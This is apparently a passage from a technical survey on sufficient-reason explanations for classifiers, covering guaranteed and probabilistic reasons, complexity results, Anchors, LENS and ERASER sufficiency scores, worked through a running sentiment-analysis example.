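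The third item is an odd sort of supporting argument. It contributes nothing to the score and corresponds to nothing a reader could highlight in the sentence. It is also the kind of item that can make guaranteed reasons very long. For a linear model, let dᵢ be the most that feature i can lower the score by changing from its present value. A set S guarantees a positive prediction with score z exactly when

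the sum of dᵢ over all features outside S ≤ z

The score limits which features can be left free, because each free feature could lower it. In the example, the score is 0.3 and the possible drops are 1.2 for "better", 0.5 for "hot sausages", 0.6 for "bland" and 0 for the two opposing patterns already present. If the model had 20 absent opposing patterns worth −0.2 each instead of "bland", only one of them could be left free. The smallest reason would then have 21 members, 19 of them absences.

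The order of removal can change the size of the reason, although it made no difference for the sausage sentence. One example is the student with four pluses in the admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues. If the procedure frees work experience first, the probability can fall to 0.61, which is still enough, but the procedure cannot then free any of the other three features, so the reason has size 3. If it instead frees the first application and then the exam, it ends with work experience and grades, a reason of size 2.

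To guarantee the smallest reason, Ignatiev and colleagues use a different procedure, in which each failed proposal adds a requirement. If the solver finds a counterexample to a proposed set, every sufficient set must fix at least one of the inputs that the counterexample changed. The next proposal is the smallest set that meets all the requirements collected so far.

For the sausage sentence without "bland", the procedure could run as follows:

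- With nothing fixed, removing "better" and "hot sausages" gives −1.4, so the reason must contain at least one of them.
- With "better" fixed, removing "hot sausages" gives −0.2, so the reason must contain "hot sausages".
- With "hot sausages" fixed, removing "better" gives −0.9, so the reason must contain "better" too.
- With both fixed, there is no counterexample, and the procedure stops.

This took four checks, the same number as removing patterns one at a time. But in the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

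### Combinations that cannot occur

The test above treated the four patterns as independent, but any text that matches p1 also matches p2 and p3.

Suppose only "hot sausages" is fixed. The other three patterns can be present or absent in eight combinations, two of which give a negative score. Both contain "nothing better" without a positive word, which is impossible because "better" is a positive word. Without these two combinations, the lowest score is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0, from a text that contains "hot sausages" and "nothing" but no positive word. The model counts a score of 0 as positive, so "hot sausages" alone now guarantees the prediction. The size falls from 2 to 1. With "bland" back in the model, it falls from 3 to 2.

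This result matches Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's reading of the sentence, but it depends on how the model handles a tie. If the model required a score above 0, the smallest reasons would have two members, such as "hot sausages" with "better". "Hot sausages" with "nothing better" would also be one. "Nothing better" opposes the prediction, but its presence guarantees that a positive word is present too.

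The example illustrates a common objection to guaranteed reasons, that they can be too long because they guarantee the prediction even for inputs that could never occur. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* explicitly assumes that every combination of feature values is a reasonable case. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* drops that assumption and obtains shorter reasons. It uses a technique from circuit design, where engineers give impossible inputs whatever output makes the circuit simplest. In the sausage example, this means relabelling the two contradictory combinations as "positive". The ordinary methods for finding prime implicants then work unchanged.

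Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured how much such dependencies matter for neural networks. They describe the dependencies with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how some inputs determine others. In their loan example, high expenses without a high income can cause negative cashflow, so varying cashflow independently of expenses can be misleading.

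Their case study used a network that flags households in the US food assistance programme SNAP for review of possible benefit errors. They built the causal model from the programme's regulations. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious under the causal model. In tests on artificial data, assuming independence produced 59% more causes. These were 20% larger on average and included only a third of the true minimal causes.

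These figures are indirect evidence about sufficient reasons, because Strobel and colleagues compute "actual causes", minimal sets of inputs whose change would alter the prediction, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values. The case study is also small, with 11 households in the comparison of methods. Still, the larger causes in the artificial data are consistent with the sausage example, where the independence assumption doubled the size of the reason.

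Leaving out impossible inputs is safe only if they really are impossible. No text can contain "nothing better" without "better", so that case can be safely excluded. But an unusual applicant or a data-entry error may break a dependency estimated from data, and a reason that relies on the dependency does not guarantee the prediction in those cases.

### What it costs to find the smallest reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to find the smallest guaranteed reason for several kinds of model. Their results use four standard classes of problems:

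- **P** contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check.
- **coNP** contains problems where a "no" has such a proof. Checking a guarantee is of this kind, because one counterexample disproves it.
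- **Σ₂ᴾ** ("sigma-two-P") contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?"

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Computer scientists widely believe that Σ₂ᴾ contains problems much harder than those in NP.

| Model with on/off inputs | Checking one set | Is there a reason with at most k members? |
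|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | P |
| Decision tree or diagram | P | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

For a linear model, the budget rule above solves the problem. We sort the features by how far each could lower the score, then fix those that could lower it most until the rest fit within the budget.

In a decision tree, checking a set is still easy. One follows the matching branch wherever the tree tests a fixed feature and both branches wherever it tests a free one, and the set is sufficient if no path ends in the other class. Choosing the set is hard, because the effect of fixing one feature depends on which others are fixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that the problem is NP-hard even for ordinary decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret.

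A neural network adds a second difficulty, because checking even one set means ruling out a counterexample among a huge number of possible inputs. The smallest-reason problem is then to decide whether some small set guarantees the prediction for every way of filling in the rest of the input, which is the form that defines Σ₂ᴾ.

Finding a reason that is only close to the smallest is also hard in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for a network with n inputs, guaranteeing a reason within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. For an image with 784 pixels, √n is 28.

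If a set of fixed inputs guarantees the prediction, so does any larger set that contains it. This property makes subset-minimal reasons easier to find. If the procedure cannot free an input now, it cannot free it later, when fewer inputs are fixed, so one pass through the inputs is enough. For a decision tree, each check is quick and the whole procedure takes polynomial time. A network with 784 inputs needs 784 checks, each potentially hard, but it does not require a search through 2^784 subsets. The property fails when the prediction only has to hold with a certain probability.

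### Additive models and the effect of interactions

Additive models lie between linear models and general neural networks. Each feature goes through a function of its own, and the model adds up the results:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In a neural additive model, each of these functions is a small neural network. A feature can have a complicated effect, such as raising the score at middle values and lowering it at both extremes, but its effect never depends on the other features. The budget rule still applies, but dᵢ is now fᵢ at the feature's present value minus the lowest value fᵢ can take.

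How hard it is to find that lowest value depends on which values the feature can take. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if every feature has a short fixed list of possible values, finding the smallest reason takes polynomial time whatever the functions are, because an algorithm can try each value. If features can vary continuously, the problem remains polynomial when the functions are splines (smooth curves made from simple polynomials), but becomes coNP-hard when they are neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees).

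Even in the harder case, additive networks are much easier to explain than general ones. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives an algorithm that first computes upper and lower bounds on each feature's possible drop. It narrows the bounds only until it can rank the features, which takes less computation than finding the exact drops. A binary search over the ranking then finds how many of the top features have to be fixed. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the full model.

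This advantage disappears when features interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that also add up functions of several features, such as f(x₁, x₂). They prove that the smallest-reason problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard again, even when each function takes at most a fixed number of features. A feature that appears in two functions may lower one while raising the other, so the possible drops can no longer simply be added together.

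They offer two ways around this. If the interactions fall into small, separate groups, applying the budget rule to whole groups instead of single features still gives the smallest reason. For other models, they propose a stricter test called strong sufficiency, which lets a free feature take different values in different functions at the same time. The possible drops then add up again, but the test also includes impossible inputs.

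In the example, x₂ is free and appears in two functions. If x₂ is 0, the functions give −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they give 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction holds. The stricter test lets x₂ be 0 in the first function and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so it rejects a sufficient set. Treating the four sausage patterns as independent likewise allowed "better" to be present for one pattern and absent for another.

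If P ≠ NP, or if similar gaps exist between the higher classes, these hardness results imply that no algorithm can find the smallest reason in polynomial time for every network. Refaeli and colleagues make the stronger claim that their problem requires exponentially many checks in the worst case, but Σ₂ᴾ-hardness alone does not imply this.

### Guarantees for small changes only

Most recent work on neural networks weakens the guarantee to make it practical. The free features can move only a small distance ε from their current values, rather than take any value. The condition then has to hold only for inputs z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖z − x‖ is some measure of the distance between z and x. Tools for neural network verification, which prove that no input in a given region changes a network's output, can check this for networks of moderate size.

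Bassan, Huang and Katz report a complaint that guarantees over the whole input space can produce reasons too large to be informative. The restriction also addresses this. A smaller region contains fewer possible counterexamples, so the smallest reason either shrinks or stays the same size.

A guarantee for a given ε does not cover larger changes. Suppose an applicant's income and debt guarantee a loan refusal for ε = 0.1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Changing the other features by up to a tenth of their range could not have altered the decision, but the applicant cannot learn from this whether a very different employment history would have helped.

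The size of the reason also depends on ε, so a reported size means little without that value. If ε is small enough, the prediction holds even when all the features vary within it, and the smallest reason is the empty set. With on/off inputs such as text patterns, this happens for every ε below 1, because no input can change by less than 1.

The restricted and unrestricted questions can have very different answers, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur found in experiments on handwritten digits. They tested sets of pixels found by Anchors, a method that searches for small sufficient sets by sampling. When an attack algorithm changed each of the other pixels by up to 0.12, 97.5% of the sets kept the prediction. Setting all the other pixels to zero left the prediction unchanged for only 16.1%. Setting a bright pixel to zero is a much larger change than 0.12, so a set can do very well on the restricted test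 and still leave out most of what the network needs to recognise the digit.

### Measured sizes and running times

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* compares its algorithm with the one-at-a-time procedure on three datasets: breast cancer diagnosis, a credit dataset and applications for home equity credit (HELOC). The one-at-a-time procedure removed features either in a fixed order or in an order based on how sensitive the model was to each. All the guarantees cover only small changes. Each entry gives the average number of features in the reason and the average time to find it.

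| Dataset | Smallest reason | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The difference between "smallest" and "subset-minimal" is large here. On the breast cancer data, the subset-minimal result overstates the number of reasons the model needs by a factor of four. A good removal order nearly eliminated the difference on the credit data but had little effect on the breast cancer data, so it isn't a reliable solution. The new algorithm was also faster on two of the datasets, but slower on HELOC.

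The same paper also tested a faster method, which estimated how far each feature could lower the score by evaluating 1,000 evenly spaced values and taking the lowest result, rather than proving the limit. This cut the average time to 5 seconds on the credit data and 7 seconds on HELOC. The reasons were also shorter, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features, but a verifier found that only 31% and 25% of them were sufficient. Sampling had missed narrow dips in the functions, so many of the reasons were short because they left out necessary features.

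Refaeli and colleagues ran similar comparisons on nine datasets with models that include interactions between pairs of features, again for small changes (ε = 0.1). In models whose interactions form small separate groups, their method found smaller reasons on average than either removal order on all nine datasets, and it was the fastest on seven. For German credit applications, its reasons used 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the two removal orders, and it took 216 seconds on average, compared with 3,064 and 1,620.

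The results for strong sufficiency were more mixed. The method was faster on eight datasets but gave the smallest average reason on only four. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, its reasons used 51% of the features, while those from removal by sensitivity used 40%. The difference arises because the method's test includes impossible inputs. The smallest set that passes this stricter test can be larger than a subset-minimal set under the ordinary test.

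On the breast cancer data, the smallest reasons in the grouped models contained 1.6% of the features on average. The standard version of that dataset has 30 features, so this is about half a feature per prediction. For many patients, the smallest reason must have been empty, because no change within ε could alter the prediction. An empty reason shows that the prediction is stable, but a doctor can't learn from it what the prediction was based on.

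### Networks that output their own reasons

The methods so far explain a network after training, and they take seconds or minutes even for small models. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train a network to produce a short reason with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training.

The network has a second output, which gives every input feature a value between 0 and 1. Features with a value of at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. During training, the network processes each example twice, once as it is and once with the features outside the proposed reason changed. Training balances three goals: predicting the correct class, giving the same prediction on the changed input, and keeping the reason small.

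The outside features can take a fixed neutral value or random values, or an attack algorithm can look for small changes that alter the prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur used the attack version for three image tasks, with changes of up to 0.12 per feature:

| Dataset | Average size of reason | Reasons that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.4% of the input | 99.3% | +0.15 |
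| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

For a digit, 1.4% is about 11 of the 784 pixels. Producing a reason took a tiny fraction of a second, while the methods that explained ordinary networks afterwards took 2 to 4.5 minutes per image on ImageNet.

These reasons are not guaranteed to be sufficient, because the figures measure only how often an attack failed to change the prediction, and a stronger attack might have succeeded. On ImageNet, nearly a fifth of the reasons failed even this test. Proving that a particular reason is sufficient would still require running a verifier on it, and verifiers do not yet scale to the largest networks.

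The size of a reason also depends on how the network was trained. For handwritten digits, the average reason covered 1.4% of the image when the other pixels were changed by attacks, 0.65% when they were given random values and 23.7% when they were set to zero. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, so these are not three measurements of the same model. Giving more weight to small size in training produces smaller reasons that fail more often. As that weight approaches zero, the size settles at about half the image, which the researchers attribute to the random starting values and the 0.5 threshold.

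On text, the reasons were much longer. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained versions of the language model BERT to classify film reviews from the IMDB website. With all other words replaced by BERT's mask token, the reasons covered 29% of the review on average and kept the prediction in 98.1% of cases. With the other words replaced at random, they covered 50% and kept it in 95.7%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both versions. On the masking test, SIS, a method that explains an ordinary network after training, kept the prediction in 97.9% of cases with 23% of the review. But SIS took 15 seconds per review instead of about a millisecond, so the main gain from training a network to explain itself was speed for film reviews.

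## Reasons that make the prediction probable

Guaranteed reasons can be long because they also have to cover inputs that rarely or never occur. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A linear model has 1,000 on/off features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model answers "yes" when the total reaches 1,250. For an input with every feature on, a guaranteed reason needs 251 features: the first and any 250 of the others. If we instead fix only the first feature and flip a coin for each of the rest, about 500 of them will be on. The chance that fewer than 250 are on is below one in a million, so the first feature alone makes a "yes" almost certain.

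### Same decision, or same confidence

To relax the guarantee, we need a probability distribution D over inputs. Let x be the input to explain and S the set of features fixed at their values in x. The same-decision probability of S is the chance that an input drawn from D gets the same class as x, given that it agrees with x on S:

SDP(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ], with z drawn from D

S is a δ-sufficient reason if this probability is at least δ. When δ is 1, a δ-sufficient reason is the same as a guaranteed reason, provided every input has nonzero probability.

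The term "same-decision probability" comes from work on Bayesian networks, where it measures how likely a decision is to stay the same after further evidence. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives the example of using partial medical evidence to decide whether a patient is a smoker, with a decision threshold of 55%. The same-decision probability was 83.88%, which the paper treats as the degree of confidence in the decision.

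*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) compares the same-decision probability with the expected prediction, which is the average probability the model gives to the predicted class when the free features vary according to D. The expected prediction distinguishes narrow decisions from confident ones, which the same-decision probability counts equally.

The sausage sentence illustrates both measures. Suppose each pattern outside S is independently on with probability one half, and a score of exactly 0 counts as positive.

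| Patterns fixed as present | Cases that stay positive | Same-decision probability | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| p3, "better" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| p4, "hot sausages" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| p3 and p4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| p2, "nothing", and p3 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

With "better" fixed, the verdict fails only when both opposing patterns are present and "hot sausages" is absent, so "better" is enough by itself at a threshold of 0.85. At 0.9, the reason must include both supporting patterns, as the guaranteed reason did. The expected prediction for that pair is 0.71, higher than the model's 0.574 for the actual sentence, because the opposing patterns are now present only half the time.

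Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction, partly because it is easier to compute. For several combinations of classifier and distribution, an algorithm can find it exactly in polynomial time, whereas the same-decision probability is hard to compute even for very simple models. They also prove that a high expected prediction implies a minimum same-decision probability. If T is the decision threshold and U is the highest probability the model can give once S is fixed, then

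SDP(S) > (EP(S) − T) / (U − T)

The bound holds because cases with the other verdict contribute less than T to the average and cases with the same verdict contribute at most U, so the average can be high only if many cases have the same verdict. The bound can be loose. With "better" fixed, EP is 0.66, T is 0.5 and U is 0.83, so the bound is only 0.47, although the true value is 0.875.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

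The sausage example has 16 cases, but a text with 100 words has more than 10³⁰ combinations of present and absent words, so the usual solution is to sample. By a standard inequality that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 18,400 random samples are enough to estimate any such probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known method based on this idea. An anchor is a rule, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'", under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. To measure a rule's precision, the method generates altered inputs that satisfy the rule and computes the share that keep the original prediction. This is the same-decision probability under the distribution that generates them. Among rules with a precision of at least 0.95, the method selects for high coverage,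 which is the share of inputs the rule applies to.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the condition that gives the rule the highest estimated precision. To save queries to the model, it concentrates its sampling on the candidate with the highest estimate so far and the one that could still plausibly surpass it, until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. It then samples the chosen candidate further until the confidence interval for its precision lies entirely above or below 0.95.

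A short anchor can expose a flaw in a model. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a system that answers questions about a photograph says "dog" in response to almost any question containing the word "What". One supporting argument is enough here because almost nothing else affects the answer.

The original paper describes replacing words outside the anchor with similar words of the same part of speech. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released software's default for text is to replace each word outside the anchor, with probability one half, with a blank token, and to look for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. Two people who both report "an anchor at 0.95" may therefore have tested different things.

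By default, the software uses the same coin flip as in the table above but applies it to words, which changes the result for the sausage sentence. Fixing "better" keeps the positive verdict with a probability of only 5/8, because "hot sausages" remains only if both words do. Fixing "hot" and "sausages" keeps the verdict every time, because blanking "better" also removes the pattern "nothing better". No single word or other pair reaches 0.95, so the shortest anchor is "hot sausages", the phrase that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni regard as the real reason for the prediction.

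A search that adds one word at a time could miss this anchor. "Better", "hot" and "sausages" tie at 5/8 in the first round, so a search that starts with "better" reaches 0.95 only after adding the other two. Keeping several candidates in each round avoids the problem here.

### Sampling from a model of the data

Random alterations can produce inputs that are nothing like real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore learn the distribution of the inputs from data, using a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate many probabilities exactly. Their method looks for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, and breaks ties in favour of the set whose values are more common.

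One experiment used a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. Over 50 test images, the sets of pixels that Anchors returned had an average same-decision probability of 0.66, despite a target of 0.95. Sets of the same size from Wang and colleagues' method averaged 0.86, and sets of 10 pixels averaged 0.99. Wang and colleagues call the Anchors results overconfident, but they measured all these probabilities under the learned circuit, which their method uses and Anchors does not. The experiment therefore shows that an assurance based on one distribution may not hold under another, but it does not show that Anchors missed its target under the distribution it uses.

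The other experiment used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income. The researchers cut it to 11 features so that they could find the smallest guaranteed reasons by brute force.

| Method | Average number of features | Average same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest guaranteed reason | 4.30 | 1 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 1 feature | 1.0 | 0.88 |
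| Wang and colleagues, at most 2 features | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 |

Accepting an average probability of 0.95 instead of certainty more than halved the number of features. But the standard deviation was 0.08, so for some people the probability with two features was much lower. Anchors did at least as well as the new method here, so the benefit of modelling the data seems to depend on how badly random alterations misrepresent the data.

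### When a larger set is less sufficient

Adding a member to a guaranteed reason never removes the guarantee. This property is called monotonicity, and probabilities lack it, so adding a member can lower the probability of the verdict. In the sausage example, fixing "better" keeps the verdict with probability 7/8, but also fixing "nothing" lowers this to 3/4, because "nothing" counts against the verdict and would otherwise be absent half the time. Fixing "nothing better" as well lowers the probability to 1/2, and then adding "hot sausages" raises it to 1.

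This breaks the shortcut for finding subset-minimal reasons, which starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each one once. If the threshold is 0.85 and the pass tries "hot sausages" first, freeing it while the other three patterns stay fixed gives a probability of 1/2, so it has to stay fixed. The same is true of "better". The pass then frees the two opposing patterns and ends with "better" and "hot sausages", even though "better" alone is enough once the opposing patterns are free. A single pass can therefore report more arguments than necessary, because it doesn't retry features that could be freed later.

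For linear models, this problem is easy to fix. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, a set from which no single feature can be removed is also subset-minimal, so repeating the passes until nothing changes is enough. If all the features also have the same chance of being on, the smallest set can be found directly by adding features in order of how much they help the prediction. The probability never falls as features are added, because it reaches 1 before any opposing features are added. In the sausage sentence, it rises from 9/16 to 7/8 to 1 and stays there.

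Other models offer no such protection. Suppose a filter approves a payment if the account is verified and the sender and recipient are either both in France or both outside it. Each of them is equally likely to be in any of ten countries, and half of all accounts are verified. For an approved payment within France from a verified account, the probabilities are:

- 1 with all three facts fixed
- 0.5 without the verification
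- 0.1 without either person's location
- 0.82 with only the verification fixed, because both people are usually outside France

At a threshold of 0.8, no single fact can be removed from the full set, so even repeated passes leave all three facts in place. The smallest reason contains only one fact, and a search can find it only by removing both locations at once. In general, a search may have to consider removing any combination of features.

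Requiring a reason only to make the prediction probable gives shorter reasons, but makes minimal ones much harder to find. Bassan and colleagues recount that finding a subset-minimal reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time when the reason must guarantee the prediction, but is NP-hard under the weaker requirement.

Some methods assume monotonicity. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) explains classifiers of point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points. It divides an object into regions and searches for the smallest set of regions that preserves the prediction with a given probability when patches from other objects replace the rest. A logic solver generates candidate sets, and the method tests each one by random sampling. If a set fails, the method assumes that all its subsets fail too and skips them, which saves a lot of computation.

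That step is valid only under monotonicity. With the sausage patterns and a threshold of 0.85, rejecting the pair "nothing" and "better" would also rule out "better", even though "better" passes the threshold alone. MiSS would still find "better" because it tests each unit individually before the main search, but it has no such safeguard for sets of two or more. Xing and Lagniez state the monotonicity assumption, and their proof that the method finds the smallest set depends on it. If monotonicity fails, testing the removal of each region in turn shows only that no single region can be dropped.

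Each returned set has passed its own sampling test, so the assumption does not affect whether the set is sufficient. On ModelNet40, a collection of object models, MiSS explanations preserved the prediction in 87% of samples for one classifier and 90% for another, compared with 59% and 83% for Anchors. On the ShapeNet collection, the two methods were within about two percentage points of each other. These results support the claim that MiSS finds sufficient sets, but they do not test whether it finds the smallest ones.

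Monotonicity holds again when the explanation is about the model in general. Bassan and colleagues average the same-decision probability over all inputs and prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average. Over the 16 combinations of sausage patterns, fixing the state of p3 gives an average of 0.70, and fixing p2 as well raises it to 0.72. Knowing whether "nothing" is present lowers the probability for some texts but raises it by more for others. Removing features one at a time therefore leads to a subset-minimal set. However, that set describes which features usually determine the model's prediction, and it may not be sufficient for the particular sentence being explained.

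### Producing an outcome that was absent

The same-decision probability gives a feature credit for verdicts that would have been the same without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a causal measure that does not. His probability of sufficiency is

P(y_x | x′, y′)

The measure covers only cases where the cause and the outcome are both absent, written x′ and y′. The term y_x means that the outcome would occur if someone brought the cause about.

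Without "better", two of the eight combinations of the other patterns are already positive. Adding it turns five of the other six positive, so its probability of sufficiency is 5/6, slightly below the 7/8 found earlier. Without "hot sausages", three of the eight combinations are already positive, and adding it turns three of the other five positive. Its probability of sufficiency is therefore 3/5, compared with a same-decision probability of 3/4. "Better" still ranks first, but part of the apparent sufficiency of "hot sausages" came from texts that were already positive without it.

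Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), offer a framework that includes both measures. It has four parts:

- the model f
- a context, which is a distribution D built from the input and the cases one wants to compare it with
- a set of candidate factors, each a condition that a case can meet or fail
- an order of preference among the factors, for example that fewer conditions are better

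The probability that factor c is sufficient for outcome y is then P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1), with z drawn from the context. If the context consists of random alterations of the input, this probability is the precision of an anchor. It is Pearl's measure if the context consists of cases where the cause and outcome were both absent and someone then introduced the cause. A factor is minimal if its probability reaches the chosen threshold and that of no factor preferred to it does.

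Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, tests candidates in order of preference. It does not rule out other factors when it rejects one, so it does not rely on monotonicity. The drawback is that the number of candidates doubles with each added feature. For spam emails, they kept this number manageable by dividing each message into about ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line.

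In a test on 100 cases from a German credit dataset, LENS reached the required probability of 0.9 every time, while Anchors fell short in 14 cases. Anchors was set to allow a 10% chance of error, so 14 failures are not far from what its users should expect.

Their text examples show how much the number of supporting arguments depends on what replaces the missing words. A classifier of film reviews labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors returned six of the seven words. LENS, which starts with blank tokens and puts original words back, found that either "choose" or "even" alone was enough. The prediction therefore has either six supporting arguments or one. Replacing only "better" with a blank makes the prediction positive, so the other six words together are not sufficient, even though they include both "choose" and "even". This is the same failure of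 monotonicity as in the sausage sentence, but in a trained neural network.

The token used to fill the gaps in a text must also be chosen. For another review, Watson and colleagues found that the classifier classified the usual blank token as positive. Because they were trying to explain a positive prediction, they filled the gaps with the word "plate" instead.

### A count that depends on two choices

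One objection is that the result depends on choices made by the person counting. In the sausage example, the model needs no supporting arguments at a threshold of 0.5, one at 0.85 and two at 0.9. Changing the distribution can also change which argument it needs. The coin flips include impossible texts that match "nothing better" but lack either "nothing" or a positive word. Removing them leaves 10 of the 16 combinations. If these are equally likely, "hot sausages" preserves the verdict every time and "better" in only 5 of 6 cases. At a threshold of 0.85, the one sufficient pattern is then "hot sausages" instead of "better", and at 0.9 the count falls from two to one.

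A small increase in the threshold δ can make the smallest reason much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for some linear models, raising δ by any fixed amount multiplies the size of the smallest reason by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

Watson and colleagues would answer that the context is part of the question. A rejected loan applicant might want a comparison with all successful applicants or only with those of a similar age, and there is no reason to expect the same explanation for both comparisons. Guaranteed reasons also require a choice of context, since someone has to decide which inputs are possible. They treat every possible input alike, which is a strong assumption when some are a million times more common than others.

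Subercaseaux and colleagues let the threshold vary slightly around the requested value, because a loan applicant is unlikely to care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants, but will notice if it is much longer. For linear models with coin-flip features, an efficient algorithm can then find, with high probability, a smallest reason for some threshold in that range.

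This defence works better for the threshold than for the distribution. A reader can judge whether a threshold of 0.95 is high enough, but errors in a learned distribution are much harder to notice. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can lead to worse explanations. A high average can also hide a systematic exception. If an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants, the remaining 5% could be scattered at random or all belong to one small group for whom the stated reasons are never enough.

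Reporting the best probability for each number of arguments removes the need to choose a threshold in advance. Under the coin flips, the best probability for the sausage sentence is 0.56 with no arguments, 0.875 with one and 1 with two. Wang and colleagues' search can produce a similar list in a single run, because it keeps the best set it has found at each size. The list still depends on the distribution, so anyone publishing it has to state how the free features vary.

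## Keeping only the explanation and measuring what the model loses

One can test an explanation by deleting everything outside it, running the model once more and measuring how much of its confidence remains. This takes less computation than sampling thousands of altered inputs.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this test its standard form. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that justify each answer. Researchers call such a passage a rationale. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class when it reads the full text x, and m(r) the probability it gives the same class when it reads only the rationale r. Then

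sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r)

A score of 0 means the model is as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. A positive score means it is less confident with the rationale alone, and a negative score means it is more confident. Lower scores count as better.

Many explanation methods give every token (a word or part of a word) an importance score instead of selecting a passage. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues keep only the top-ranked tokens. They can keep as many tokens as people marked on average in the dataset. To avoid relying on a single length, they also average the sufficiency score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

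They report the same average for random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.330 and LIME's rankings 0.093, so LIME clearly found words that mattered to the model. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, random rankings scored 0.487. Rankings based on attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different tokens, did worse, at 0.583.

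### The sausage sentence, word by word

In the sausage sentence, deleting words also deletes any patterns that need them:

| Words kept | Total | Probability of "positive" | Sufficiency score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0 | positive |
| "better" | 1.1 | 0.750 | −0.176 | positive |
| "hot sausages" | 0.4 | 0.599 | −0.024 | positive |
| "nothing better" | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.124 | negative |
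| No words | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.099 | negative |

"Better" is enough by itself here, although the support count for the flat list was 2, because the test deleted "nothing" too.

If lower scores are better, "better" ranks above "hot sausages" as an explanation, which is the opposite of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's view. The model is more confident when given only "better" because the input no longer includes the word that undercuts it. A strongly negative score can therefore mean that the explanation leaves out evidence against the prediction. An explanation that reproduces the model's actual confidence would score near 0, and "hot sausages" comes close to that.

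The last row shows why the predicted class should be reported along with the score. Deleting the whole sentence lowers the model's probability for its original class by less than 0.1, but it changes which class the model predicts.

### From a score to a count

One can turn the test into a count by adding tokens in order of importance and counting how many it takes to restore the original prediction. These tokens are sufficient in the baseline sense of Bassan and colleagues.

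The count depends on the ranking. Three reasonable rankings of the words in the sausage sentence give three different answers:

- **By the largest supporting pattern each word belongs to:** "better" comes first and restores the prediction alone, so the count is 1.
- **By how much the total falls when one deletes the word:** "hot" and "sausages" tie for first place at 0.5, ahead of "better" at 0.3. The model needs both "hot" and "sausages" to match the pattern, so the count is 2.
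- **By how much the total changes in either direction:** "nothing" comes first, because deleting it raises the total by 1.3. "Hot" and "sausages" follow, and the three words together bring the total to exactly 0, which this model counts as positive. The count is 3.

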